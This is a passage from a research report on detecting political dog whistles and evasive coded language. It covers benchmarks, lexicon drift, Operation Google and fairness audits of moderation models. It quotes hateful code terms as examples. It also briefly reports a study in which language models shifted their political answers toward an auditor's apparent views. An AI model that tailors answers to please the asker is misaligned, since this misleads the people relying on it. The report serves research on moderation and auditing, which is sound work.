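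| Gab | EarShot PREDICT | 14.81% | 1.65% | 5.70 | 6 |
| Gab | EarShot DIRECT | 2.97% | 13.58% | 3.52 | 33 |
| Twitter | Word2Vec | 2.97% | 1.47% | 2.47 | 33 |
| Twitter | Masked model | 0.58% | 0.74% | 0.61 | 171 |
| Twitter | EarShot PREDICT | 10.00% | 1.47% | 4.63 | 9 |
| Twitter | EarShot DIRECT | 0.94% | 60.29% | 1.17 | 105 |

Sasse and colleagues write that the earlier methods all scored below 5 percent, but Word2Vec scored 5.91 percent on Reddit. The better version of EarShot beat the best earlier method by 17.4 points on Reddit, 3.8 on Gab and 2.2 on Twitter.

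The Reddit result is inflated because every post had already passed a check for dog whistles. Even the Twitter collection, which the researchers call realistic, has unusually many listed terms, one for every seven tweets. Precision on ordinary tweets would probably be lower.

PREDICT's lead on Twitter is based on very few terms. There were about 140 codes to find, so a recall of 1.47 percent means it found two. At 10 percent precision, it must have proposed only about 20 candidates. Word2Vec had the same recall, and the comparison would have changed considerably if either method had found one more code or one fewer. The Gab figures are also uncertain, because the paper's count of 77 codes in those posts doesn't fit its recall percentages.

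DIRECT found about 85 codes on Twitter but proposed roughly 9,000 candidates. Checking them at a minute each would take 150 hours. A large platform might find that worthwhile to learn 85 codes it didn't already know about.

PREDICT's filter may also remove the posts that matter most, because a hate speech classifier is likely to discard a dog whistle in a polite sentence. On Gab, PREDICT mostly found explicit slurs, while Word2Vec found less obvious terms such as "chosenites" and "africanization". None of the methods found emoji codes such as the glass of milk, and they had trouble with ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve".

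These tests used small open language models from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes when reading the retrieved posts, but they couldn't identify a code in a post that the nearest-neighbour search didn't retrieve.

### When a real discovery counts as a mistake

FETCH! counts a candidate as correct only if it is on a fixed list, so proposing a new code lowers a system's precision. On Gab, EarShot proposed "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the *Black Panther* films. One user had written "I hate Wakandans", apparently meaning Black people. On Reddit, it proposed "zogbots", which comes from a conspiracy theory about a "Zionist Occupied Government". Neither term was on the list, so both counted as errors.

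Some apparent errors in detecting drug slang also turned out to be real codes. Zhu and colleagues examined ten of their highest-ranked "false positives" and judged that five were real euphemisms missing from the official list. Zhu and Bhat's false positives included "magic mushroom" and "nitrous oxide". If half of EarShot's errors on Reddit were also real codes, its precision would be 60 percent instead of 20.

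That is probably too generous. Political codes are harder to verify than drug slang. Sasse and colleagues also count "brainwashing" as a new dog whistle, but in one of their examples the writer openly calls public schools "brainwashing cesspools". Researchers checking their own system's errors have a reason to be lenient. It would be better to have outside experts judge the candidates without knowing which system, if any, proposed them.

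The benchmark can also make a language model look better than it is. The Mendelsohn glossary was published in 2023, so a model trained later may have seen the hidden codes along with their meanings, as Sasse and colleagues acknowledge. Their best models tended to find older, better-known codes and had more trouble with recent ones such as "jogger", which dates from 2020. A stricter test would use only codes that appeared after the model's training data ended. Such codes are hard to collect, and *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* lists poor coverage of rare and highly novel forms among its limitations.

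### More codes from the same movement

Methods that start from known codes tend to find more codes used by the same people. Magu and Luo could start from "skypes" and find "googles" because users put both in the same tweets, as in "No Skypes, googles, or yahoos". All the codes they set out to find belonged to Operation Google. A search like this is unlikely to find 161, the antifascist number code, because few people would use it alongside "skypes".

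Even related communities can have different vocabularies. De Kock compared which in-group words different parts of the manosphere favoured. The preferences of pick-up artists and The Red Pill, another community focused on seduction, correlated at 0.73. Those of incels correlated negatively with every other group's, so pick-up artists' terms would be poor seeds for finding incel terms. De Kock suggests that a lack of variety in the seeds may explain why the seed-based methods did badly in the LISTN tests.

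The FETCH! benchmark can't reveal this problem because its seeds and its hidden codes both come from the Mendelsohn glossary, which has many more codes from the American right than from any other group. A system that found only the codes of the American far right would lose very few points.

Choosing posts by seed terms has a similar effect. *Monitoring the evolution of antisemitic discourse on extremist social media using BERT* (2024) selected posts containing known antisemitic terms such as "cabal" and "new world order". Its system then grouped the posts by theme as new batches arrived. It could track how those conversations changed, but it would miss a new code if the people using that code avoided the old terms.

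Starting from plain words would help, because a masked model could search for substitutes for "Jews", "Christians", "police" and "immigrants" without knowing any codes for them. It would still miss codes that don't replace a name. LISTN doesn't need seeds either, but someone has to choose the forums. None of these studies ran the same method on the forums of opposing political movements.

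## Keeping up as communities change their codes

A lexicon lists the codes people were using when someone compiled it. After that, some codes spread to new communities, some fall out of use and some become ordinary slang. This is called drift, and it makes a detector less accurate even if the software stays the same.

### Why codes rise and decline

*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (Sayeed, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised life cycle in which a dog whistle rises and then declines with its usefulness to the speaker. That usefulness depends on sensitivity (how reliably the in-group picks up the covert meaning) and specificity (how reliably everyone else misses it). The recognition rates in the experiment on Bush's "wonder-working power" give a sensitivity of about 0.89 among Pentecostals and a specificity of about 0.91 in the general sample.

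In an invented example, 20 of every 100 listeners belong to the in-group, and each outsider who notices the code reduces the speaker's support by as much as one insider adds. At the rates above, the speaker gains about 18 supporters and loses about 7. Once more than 22 percent of outsiders notice, the speaker loses more supporters than they gain, so the code no longer helps them.

When outsiders notice a code, it harms the speaker only if they object to it, which is why Sayeed and colleagues treat "hostile" out-groups separately. Bush's phrase came from a hymn, and few people who learned this had much reason to object, so he could have gone on using it. Many more people would object to a politician whose code turned out to be an attack on Jews.

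In the full cycle, someone coins a code in a small community, it spreads through the in-group, and eventually an outsider explains it in public. Speakers may then abandon it, as politicians did with "Willie Horton", or keep using it without pretending it has an innocent meaning. The people it targets may also reclaim it. Codes can skip or repeat stages.

### Different changes cause different errors

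| Change | Why people do it | Usual error by an old detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate replacement | The old code gets posts removed or draws criticism | Misses the new code |
| Wearing-out of a euphemism | The polite word has picked up the unpleasantness of what it names | Misses the new polite word |
| Joking or casual adoption | Outsiders find the term funny or useful | Flags ordinary slang |
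| Reclaiming | The targets want to weaken the term | Flags the people it was aimed at |

Linguists call the second process the euphemism treadmill. English speakers have moved from "lavatory" to "toilet" to "bathroom" without trying to deceive anyone. A system that treats every new substitute as evasion will misclassify this kind of change.

Some vocabulary from the Incels forum has spread into casual use. The fragment "maxx" was one of the seven that helped to identify the forum's in-group words. Many young people now add "maxxing" to the name of almost any activity, so someone who writes "sleepmaxxing" is probably just talking about getting more sleep.

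The triple brackets that neo-Nazis put around Jewish names were exposed and reclaimed within months. After the press reported the practice in June 2016, thousands of people, both Jewish and non-Jewish, put brackets around their own names to neutralise it, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *New far right code words emerge on social media*. A filter that flagged every set of triple brackets would then have flagged many of the people it was supposed to protect. Checking whether the brackets enclose the writer's own name would remove most of those errors.

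### Operation Google

The "skypes" and "googles" that Magu and Luo searched for came from a campaign against Conversation AI, Google's project to flag abusive comments automatically, announced in 2016. The New Statesman reported that some 4chan users responded to the project by replacing slurs with the names of Google products and other brands, hoping to turn "Google" into a slur. Any filter that blocked the new words would also have blocked comments about search engines and video calls.

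The code developed quickly. According to Mic's *4chan's new racist code*, a full list of terms appeared on 4chan on September 21. One of them, "Skittle" for a Muslim, came from a tweet Donald Trump Jr. had posted two days earlier that compared Syrian refugees to a bowl of sweets. By September 23 people were tweeting the terms with the hashtag #OperationGoogle. When Mic asked Twitter how users should report such posts, a spokesperson sent links to the company's abuse policy and to a public web page explaining the code.

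Operation Google failed as a dog whistle from the start. It reached its in-group fast because its inventors published the whole list of code words, but anyone else could read the list too. Some tweets also used the words in ways that weren't deniable, such as "gas the skypes". The campaign makes more sense as algospeak, since it was mainly meant to evade software. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, an early study of the campaign, describes its purpose as getting round both Twitter's abuse policies and automatic detection.

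The terms still drew interest after they were publicly exposed. In February 2021, *Skypes, Skittles, and Yahoos* (Spiro, 2021) reported on a paper by Gabriel Weimann and Ari Ben Am and described the same substitutions as a new form of hate slang, although they were more than four years old by then. Extremists may still have been using them, or researchers and journalists may have been repeating an old list. A lexicon compiler would need recent posts to tell which.

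### Why publishing a list changes the results

Publishing a glossary or a detector gives users of a code a reason to replace it, which is why Firoozfar and colleagues describe algospeak as a moving target. Once users switch codes, the detector's recall on new posts falls, but its score on the original test set stays the same because those posts still contain the old codes.

Publicizing a code also attracts innocent uses of it. In a hypothetical example, people use a term 100 times a week, 80 of them as a code, so a keyword filter has a precision of 80 percent. After a newspaper explains the term, half of the coded uses disappear and 160 people a week quote it to condemn or discuss it. With the original 20 innocent uses, the weekly total is now 220, of which 40 are coded, so precision falls to 18 percent. Members of Congress caused the same problem for the keyword count when they cited the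 Horton advertisement as an example of racism.

Keeping the list secret would slow this down but would also stop outsiders from checking it for mistakes or political bias. One compromise would be to publish established terms with their evidence and hold back the newest ones for a few months. The delay would achieve nothing for a code like Operation Google, whose users publish their own list.

### Two Swedish forums

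The best measurements of how political codes spread come from Sweden. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, compared two large discussion forums from 2010 to 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. The study followed three words:

- ***berika*** ("enrich"), used sarcastically to mean that immigrants commit crimes and cause damage.
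- ***återvandring*** ("re-migration"), which sounds voluntary but can mean deportation.
- ***globalist***, which can refer to Jews, to opponents of nationalism or to an elite.

To find out what the words meant to readers, the researchers used a survey in which 900 Swedes replaced each word in a sentence with another that kept the meaning. Some wrote the ordinary meaning and some the covert one. A language model then turned the covert replacements into a vector and did the same for the sentences in which forum users wrote the word each quarter. The researchers called the closeness of the two vectors the word's intensity:

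intensity = 1 − arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

An intensity near 1 means people use "re-migration" in much the same contexts as "deportation". The measure covers a whole forum over three months, so it can't show whether any one post is coded.

For *berika* and *återvandring*, changes in intensity on Flashback helped predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. Boholm and colleagues put the delay at three to nine months, with the clearest individual estimates at nine months for *berika* and at six and nine months for *återvandring*.

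The result for *globalist* was not statistically significant. Boholm and colleagues suggest that Familjeliv users may have been avoiding a word they already associated with antisemitism, which would fit the decline stage of the life cycle. But there is too little data to support any explanation. The word appeared on Familjeliv only 122 times in 14 years, and the researchers had to fill in a value for quarters with no uses.

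Even the stronger results don't show that Familjeliv users learned the codes from Flashback. Users of both forums may have been reacting to the same elections and news stories, with Flashback users reacting sooner. An earlier case study by Mathilda Åkerlund, which Boholm and colleagues summarise, gives more support to the idea that codes spread from Flashback. Åkerlund traced "culture enricher" across the Swedish web over two decades and found that Flashback helped spread it from the far right towards the mainstream.

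Whatever its cause, the order is useful to someone maintaining a detector, because a change in how Flashback uses a word may give several months' warning of a similar change elsewhere. However, intensity fluctuated around a baseline, so a code that seems to be dying out may come back. An earlier study by Boholm and Sayeed also found that the same words changed at different rates in the two forums, so one forum's history can't substitute for another's.

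### How much accuracy is lost?

Testing whether a detector keeps up with changing language means training it on posts from one period and scoring it on posts from several later ones. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) explains why a single later test isn't enough. If a model trained on 2018 posts does worse on 2021 posts than a model trained on 2020 posts, the result shows that newer training data helps, but not that the older model has got worse, because nobody has measured its score in between. Repeating the test from different starting dates guards against the chance that one year's posts were unusually hard.

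Tests of this kind have mostly covered subjects other than coded language. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) compared BERT models that differed only in the dates of their training tweets. On three collections of tweets about emergencies such as Hurricane Sandy, models trained only on tweets that predated the test tweets scored 4.1 to 6.5 F1 points lower than models trained on tweets from mixed dates. These losses appeared over short periods.

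Performance can also drop suddenly. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation in German, cites a classifier of opinions about vaccines whose performance fell by about 20 percent in early 2020, when Covid-19 became world news. A code like "Skittle", which went from a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. to a published list in two days, could cause a similar drop. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops when hate speech classifiers were applied to posts written long before or after their training data.

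*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed recent figures. The researchers gave 20 models the same hate speech task on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. They didn't train the models on early posts, so the study measures how performance varies with the year of the post, not how a classifier's performance changes in the years after training. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

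Most of that fall probably has nothing to do with language. F1 drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same, and the published scores reveal that they did become rarer. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it called everything harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts therefore depends only on how many there were:

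F1 = 2 × harmless share ÷ (1 + harmless share)

We can calculate the share of hateful posts from this, then use that share to estimate GPT-4o's error rates. Only the F1 column below comes directly from the study.

| Year | Share of posts that were hateful | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 81% | 31% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |

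If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates on the 2022 mix of posts as on the 2017 posts, its F1 would have been about 0.63. The change in the mix thus accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in F1, and an increase in false alarms accounts for the rest.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that models rely on older meanings and miss newer ones. Their example is "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that has become a political insult in Britain, usually aimed at angry, red-faced men on the right. But GPT-4o's recall didn't fall, as it should have if the model had been missing insults like this more often. The explanation may still hold for some of the other models.

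The study also compared the models' rankings on these dated posts with their rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. With only 20 models, none is clearly different from zero, so the results don't show that models that rank higher on the benchmarks do either better or worse on dated posts.

### Do language models cope better with new codes?

Firoozfar and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of new codes. They trained two traditional classifiers on some of the TikTok and Bluesky posts they had collected, then tested them on posts found with different keywords, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by memorising a list of keywords. The classifiers were about 68 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for calling every post uncoded. The three language models, given four solved examples and no taxonomy, scored between 79 and 82 percent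 on the full set, which included posts from as late as May 2026.

This is good evidence that language models depend less on having seen the particular term, but it doesn't show that they stay accurate over time. The researchers didn't report how the classifiers did on familiar keywords, so we don't know how much worse they did on unfamiliar ones. The Bluesky posts are several months older than the TikTok ones, but the platforms also differ in their users and rules, so comparing them can't show an effect of time.

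Ways of hiding a meaning may last longer than the individual codes. Firoozfar and colleagues began with categories from older studies, but a pilot sample contained several devices that didn't fit, including some uses of emoji. After they added categories, a fresh sample of 300 posts needed no new top-level ones. Some devices can't be detected from text at all, however. An earlier study of TikTok that they cite found people using gestures to avoid saying a word.

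A language model's training data ends at a cut-off date. The data can't include codes coined later, and may include little about those coined shortly before, because few people had written about them yet. A later cut-off doesn't fully solve this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The new words dated from 2020 to 2023, and GPT-4o's cut-off was October 2023. The replacements shouldn't have affected whether the sentences were hateful, but they changed GPT-4o's classification of 9.4 percent of them.

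Perspective API's classification changed in only 2.9 percent of cases, and it also had the highest F1, at 0.71 compared with GPT-4o's 0.66. Most of the new words were harmless, so the test covers unfamiliar vocabulary in general. Still, it suggests that an unfamiliar word can change how a model classifies an otherwise identical sentence.

Language models have a practical advantage because an operator can add a new code and its meaning to the prompt the same day, without retraining the model. The earlier tests with definitions and sample posts showed that this can help a great deal. But someone has to find the code first, and a lexicon that lists only "cosmopolitan" won't catch a shortened form such as "cosmos" (a hypothetical example from Sasse and colleagues).

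### A maintenance routine

A team running a detector could keep it reasonably current with five habits:

1. **Date every meaning.** Each entry should record when someone first documented the meaning, when a reviewer last confirmed it, and in which community. *HALTT* takes this approach to hate terms over more than a century of usage. Dates matter for meanings as well as words, since Kruk and colleagues found dog whistles in use with covert meanings that differed from the glossary's.
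2. **Test by date.** The team should freeze a version of the system and score it on several later periods, then repeat this from another starting date. It should report recall and the false positive rate as well as F1, so that a change in the base rate doesn't look like a change in the detector.
3. **Label fresh random posts.** Posts found by searching for known terms can't reveal how many unknown ones the system is missing.
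4. **Set an expiry date for each term.** If no reviewer has confirmed a term by then, it should stop triggering flags. The entry should stay in the lexicon, because old texts still contain the code and people may revive it.
5. **Check who is using the term.** Reviewers should read recent uses from several communities. If most now come from the term's targets, its critics or people using it as slang, the detector should require other evidence before flagging it.

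Estimating recall takes a large random sample when coded posts are rare. If 1 percent of posts are coded, 1,000 random posts will contain about ten. A detector that caught eight of them would have an estimated recall of 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. Finding 100 coded posts would mean reading about 10,000, which would take 167 hours at a minute each. Precision takes much less work to check, because 300 randomly chosen flagged posts are enough to estimate it to within about six points. A small team might therefore check precision every quarter and recall once a year, with an extra check after a major news event or a change of model.

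Teams should review terms from every political movement on the same schedule. If a team reviews far-right terms every month and antifascist ones every few years, it will miss more new codes on the left and raise more false alarms over old ones, even if its original lexicon was balanced.

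## Testing whether errors fall unevenly by politics

A platform may flag more posts from one political side because its detector is biased, or because people on that side write more coded posts. Counting flags can't tell these explanations apart. An auditor has to compare the detector's errors on each side, and partisans could complain about any of four differences:

| Measure | Complaint |
|---|---|
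| Flags per user | The detector flags our people more often. |
| False positive rate | The detector flags more of our innocent posts. |
| Recall | The detector misses more of the other side's codes. |
| Precision | A flag on one of our posts is more likely to be wrong. |

Most public arguments are about flags per user, the only one of the four that doesn't measure errors.

### Speakers and targets

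A detector can make more errors on posts *by* one side or on posts *about* one side. The two are easy to confuse because partisans often write about their opponents. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 8 percent of ordinary posts about the right and 2 percent of ordinary posts about the left, whoever wrote them. If 80 percent of each side's ordinary posts are about the other side, and the rest are about their own, the detector will wrongly flag 6.8 percent of the left's ordinary posts and 3.2 percent of the right's. Left-wing users could fairly complain, but the cause would be how the detector handles posts about the right.

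An audit therefore needs separate figures for each combination of speaker and target. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of election posts on X, comes close to this design. It compares Democratic and Republican replies to Democratic posts, and separately to Republican posts. But the study didn't check Perspective's toxicity scores against human labels for each group, so it measures how toxic Perspective rated the replies, not how often those ratings were wrong. The same comparisons would measure errors if the replies had human labels.

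Both kinds of asymmetry can occur in language models. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), a small model prompted with left-wing personas flagged more hate speech regardless of which side was the target, while two larger models flagged more when the target was on the persona's own side.

### Equal error rates, unequal flags

Suppose two groups post 10,000 texts each. Of Group A's texts, 4 percent are coded, compared with 1 percent of Group B's. The detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both groups.

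| | Coded posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 | 480 | 800 | 40% |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |

The detector is equally likely to flag a coded post from either group, and equally likely to flag an ordinary post from either group. Both groups can still make accurate complaints about it. Group A gets 39 percent more flags than Group B, and 86 percent of Group B's flags are wrong, compared with 60 percent of Group A's.

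Suppose half of Group A's codes are missing from the lexicon, so recall for Group A falls to 0.40. If nothing else changed, Group A would get 640 flags with a precision of 25 percent. But codes missing from the lexicon also can't trigger false alarms, so the false positive rate might halve too, to 0.025. Group A would then get 400 flags, 160 correct and 240 wrong. That is fewer than Group B would get, even though Group A writes four times as many coded posts.

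Group A's precision would still be 40 percent, so an auditor who read only flagged posts would notice nothing wrong.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects the measures. In this report's terms, it is:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and recall, their false positive rates must differ unless the detector raises no false alarms. In the example, raising Group B's precision to 40 percent without changing its recall would require lowering its false positive rate to 1.2 percent. The detector would then wrongly flag ordinary posts from Group A at about four times the rate for Group B.

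The equation came from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants.

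A related theorem covers systems that produce probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions: a given score means the same probability in both groups, truly positive cases get the same average score in both, and so do truly negative cases. They prove that a system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. A system can approximately meet all three only if one of those situations approximately holds.

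Using a different threshold for each group moves the inequality from error rates to precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and brings its share of missed cases close to the first group's. But by Chouldechova's equation, the second group's precision falls from 68.5 percent to about 54 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for the first. In a political detector, this would mean flagging one party's posts on weaker evidence than the other's, which users could reasonably call a double standard.

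Someone therefore has to decide which inequality is worst. If a flag removes a post automatically, the false positive rate probably matters most, because it measures the risk to people who wrote nothing coded.

### What a gap in flags can't show

Flag counts reveal little about whether a model's errors are politically uneven. In a study of the 2024 US presidential election, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's moderation model on 726,566 posts from X. The model flagged 18.9 percent of left-leaning posts, 21.4 percent of right-leaning posts and 4.0 percent of neutral posts as toxic.

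If the model had a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both sides, as in the example, these figures would mean that 18.5 percent of left-leaning posts and 21.9 percent of right-leaning posts were toxic. But if 18.5 percent of posts on each side were toxic, raising the false positive rate for the right to 0.081 would produce the same gap. The model could even be too lenient towards the right, if enough right-leaning posts were toxic.

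The gap also varied by subject. On immigration, the model flagged 18.5 percent of left-leaning posts and 36.8 percent of right-leaning ones. On the economy, it flagged 9.4 percent of left-leaning posts and 8.8 percent of right-leaning ones. Cao and colleagues warn that such models may confuse descriptions of violence with hostility. If right-leaning posts about immigration describe crimes more often, some of the gap on that subject could be false alarms. Reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged immigration posts from each side would test this.

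Using the same classifier on two groups can still bias a comparison if its error rates differ between them. The detector with the incomplete lexicon above, for example, had a recall of 0.80 for one group and 0.40 for the other. Such differences are most likely between communities with different vocabularies. Researchers sometimes argue that a shared classifier makes comparisons safe. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which compares conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, argues that any systematic bias in Perspective is common to both platforms and so doesn't affect the comparison. That would be true if Perspective made errors at the same rates on both.

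### Whose labels count?

Every error rate depends on which posts annotators judge to be coded, and their politics can affect that judgment. Suppose one party's supporters write 1,000 posts. Annotators from both parties agree that 50 are coded and 900 are ordinary, but they split along party lines on the other 50. The detector flags 40 of the agreed coded posts, 9 of the agreed ordinary posts and 40 of the disputed posts.

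If the disputed posts count as coded, the false positive rate is 1 percent (9 of 900). If they count as ordinary, it is 5.2 percent (49 of 950). Recall is 80 percent either way. Each party could audit the same detector on the same posts and reach a different conclusion about whether it was fair.

Better labelling solves some problems of this kind. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, audited speech recognition systems in India and found differences in performance between urban and rural populations, which disappeared after they cleaned up the labels. Labellers can usually establish which words someone said by listening carefully, but that won't settle whether "settler colonialist" is an antisemitic code.

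A platform can separate disagreement about its policy from failure to follow it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes having an expert in the written policy judge a subset of posts, then measuring ordinary labellers' errors against those judgments. This would show whether labellers apply the policy more strictly to one party, but not whether the policy itself is fair.

Another approach is to calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to explain a gap. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, examining whether the disparities would disappear if Black and white defendants had really reoffended at the same rate. An auditor of coded language could similarly report how many disputed posts would need a different label for the gap between parties to close. If changing two or three labels would close it, the gap is weak evidence that errors fall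 unevenly.

### Letting Republicans do the rating

The best-known attempt to remove raters' politics from the question is a study of misinformation that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes how they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted hashtags supporting Donald Trump or Joe Biden in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

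To find out whether the groups had behaved differently, the researchers looked at the news sites each user had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because conservatives often consider fact-checkers biased, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people (970 of them, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*). By the balanced group's ratings, the median user in the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group. The Trump group still shared far more such links when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings.

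That makes it hard to blame the difference in behaviour on left-leaning raters. But it doesn't prove that Twitter was fair, because the researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, and Twitter could have punished Trump supporters more harshly for the same behaviour. Mosleh and his colleagues conclude only that unequal suspensions are not by themselves evidence of bias. A claim of bias would need evidence of a difference in errors, rather than the difference in base rates that the study measured.

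Two members of the same team and a third researcher later used Community Notes on X as labels. Users can propose a note on a misleading post, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found 2.3 times as many helpful notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a separate random sample, so the difference wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

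Neither approach is easy to apply to coded language. Requiring raters to agree would exclude most of the disputed posts, and raters from any party can miss a code, so an audit needs people from each side who know the coded vocabulary.

### Swapping one group for another

A simpler test changes the group named in a sentence and checks whether the score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a model that rated "Some people are gay" as 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2 percent likely. They average the size of such differences over many pairs. A political audit also needs the direction:

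gap = average of (score with "Republicans" − score with "Democrats")

A positive gap means that the detector rates sentences about Republicans as more likely to be coded. The auditor should also report the average size of the gaps regardless of direction, because large gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in a simple average.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) uses a variation that adds a topic prefix, such as one about a party, to a text and measures the change in the false positive rate. Both methods test for asymmetry by target but don't directly test how speakers are treated.

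Swapping terms in a sentence to test for bias works only if both versions deserve the same label. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) states that its swap tests of commercial moderation services assume the swapped words are neutral and neither has a special connection with the rest of the sentence. The tests therefore used mostly short, explicit statements, and the results varied more on realistic sentences than on simple templates.

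Coded language is hard to test with matched left-wing and right-wing examples, because some codes have no counterpart and others that look like counterparts may not warrant the same treatment. The antifascist 161 and the white supremacist 1488 are both number codes that mark political allegiance. A system designed to detect codes should flag both, but one designed to detect hatred can flag only 1488 without being biased against the right. "From the River to the Sea" has no right-wing counterpart, and people would dispute whether any proposed match was equally bad.

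Language models can produce more natural pairs than a word list can. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a model to rewrite real comments so that they were no longer about a particular group. The model changed a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. Replacing only the word "Muslim" would have left the headscarves in. Human raters checked that each rewritten comment was fluent, had a similar meaning and deserved the same label.

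Insinuation is hard to preserve when a text is rewritten to make a matched pair. In one published example, the writer questions a man's loyalty and asks whether the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia or Qatar is influencing him. The rewritten version asks about Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court instead, which loses the suggestion that he serves a foreign power. For political pairs, raters from both sides should have to approve the match.

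A detector can also pass a swap test perfectly and still be badly biased. It might treat "Republicans" and "Democrats" identically in every sentence but recognise only the codes that one side uses. Garg and colleagues (2018) point out that a model can treat swapped pairs equally without having equal error rates, and vice versa.

### Testing on real posts

The main part of an audit should therefore use random samples of real posts from each side, including posts that the detector didn't flag. The auditor needs to know who wrote each post but should hide this from the annotators. Annotators from each side should label every post, and the auditor should calculate error rates separately using each side's labels. Pofcher and colleagues scored models separately against labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents.

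The samples also have to be comparable. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that adding easy negative cases lowers a system's false positive rate without changing how it treats difficult ones. If one side's sample contained thousands of posts about football, the detector would look fairer to that side than it is. Comparing posts on the same topic reduces this problem.

Differences in recall take far more data to detect than differences in false positive rates. If an auditor labelled all 20,000 posts in the two-group example, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates would be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. The gap in recall would have to be about 9 points, because Group B has only 100 coded posts. A small audit that finds no difference in recall may have had too little data to detect one.

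When the detector is a language model, the wording of the prompt could also affect the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models gave more right-leaning answers to political opinion questions when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Classification may be less sensitive to the asker's apparent politics. Still, an audit prompt shouldn't hint at the auditor's politics, and repeating the audit with a stated affiliation would show whether it changes the classifications.

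### Repeating the measurement with other models

Auditors can also check whether a finding depends on one model's political bias. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate American news transcripts from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers then used those ratings to train a smaller model, which scored all 408,464 episodes. They concluded that Fox News was further to the right than MSNBC was to the left.

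Because GPT-4o may lean left, the researchers repeated the analysis on 10,000 episodes with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models. Grok's scores were more extreme in both directions, Gemini's and DeepSeek's were closer to the centre, and Llama's were slightly further left. The main findings held with every model.

This is good evidence against a bias peculiar to GPT-4o, but all five models could share a bias if they learned from similar text. A shared bias could affect the comparison between Fox and MSNBC, which depends on where the neutral point is. From 2017 to 2020, MSNBC's score averaged 34.3 and Fox's 74.9, so MSNBC was 15.7 points from 50 and Fox was 24.9. If the true midpoint were 54.6, they would be equally partisan. The broadcast networks scored very close to 50, but that supports 50 as the midpoint only if their news is neutral, which many conservatives would dispute.

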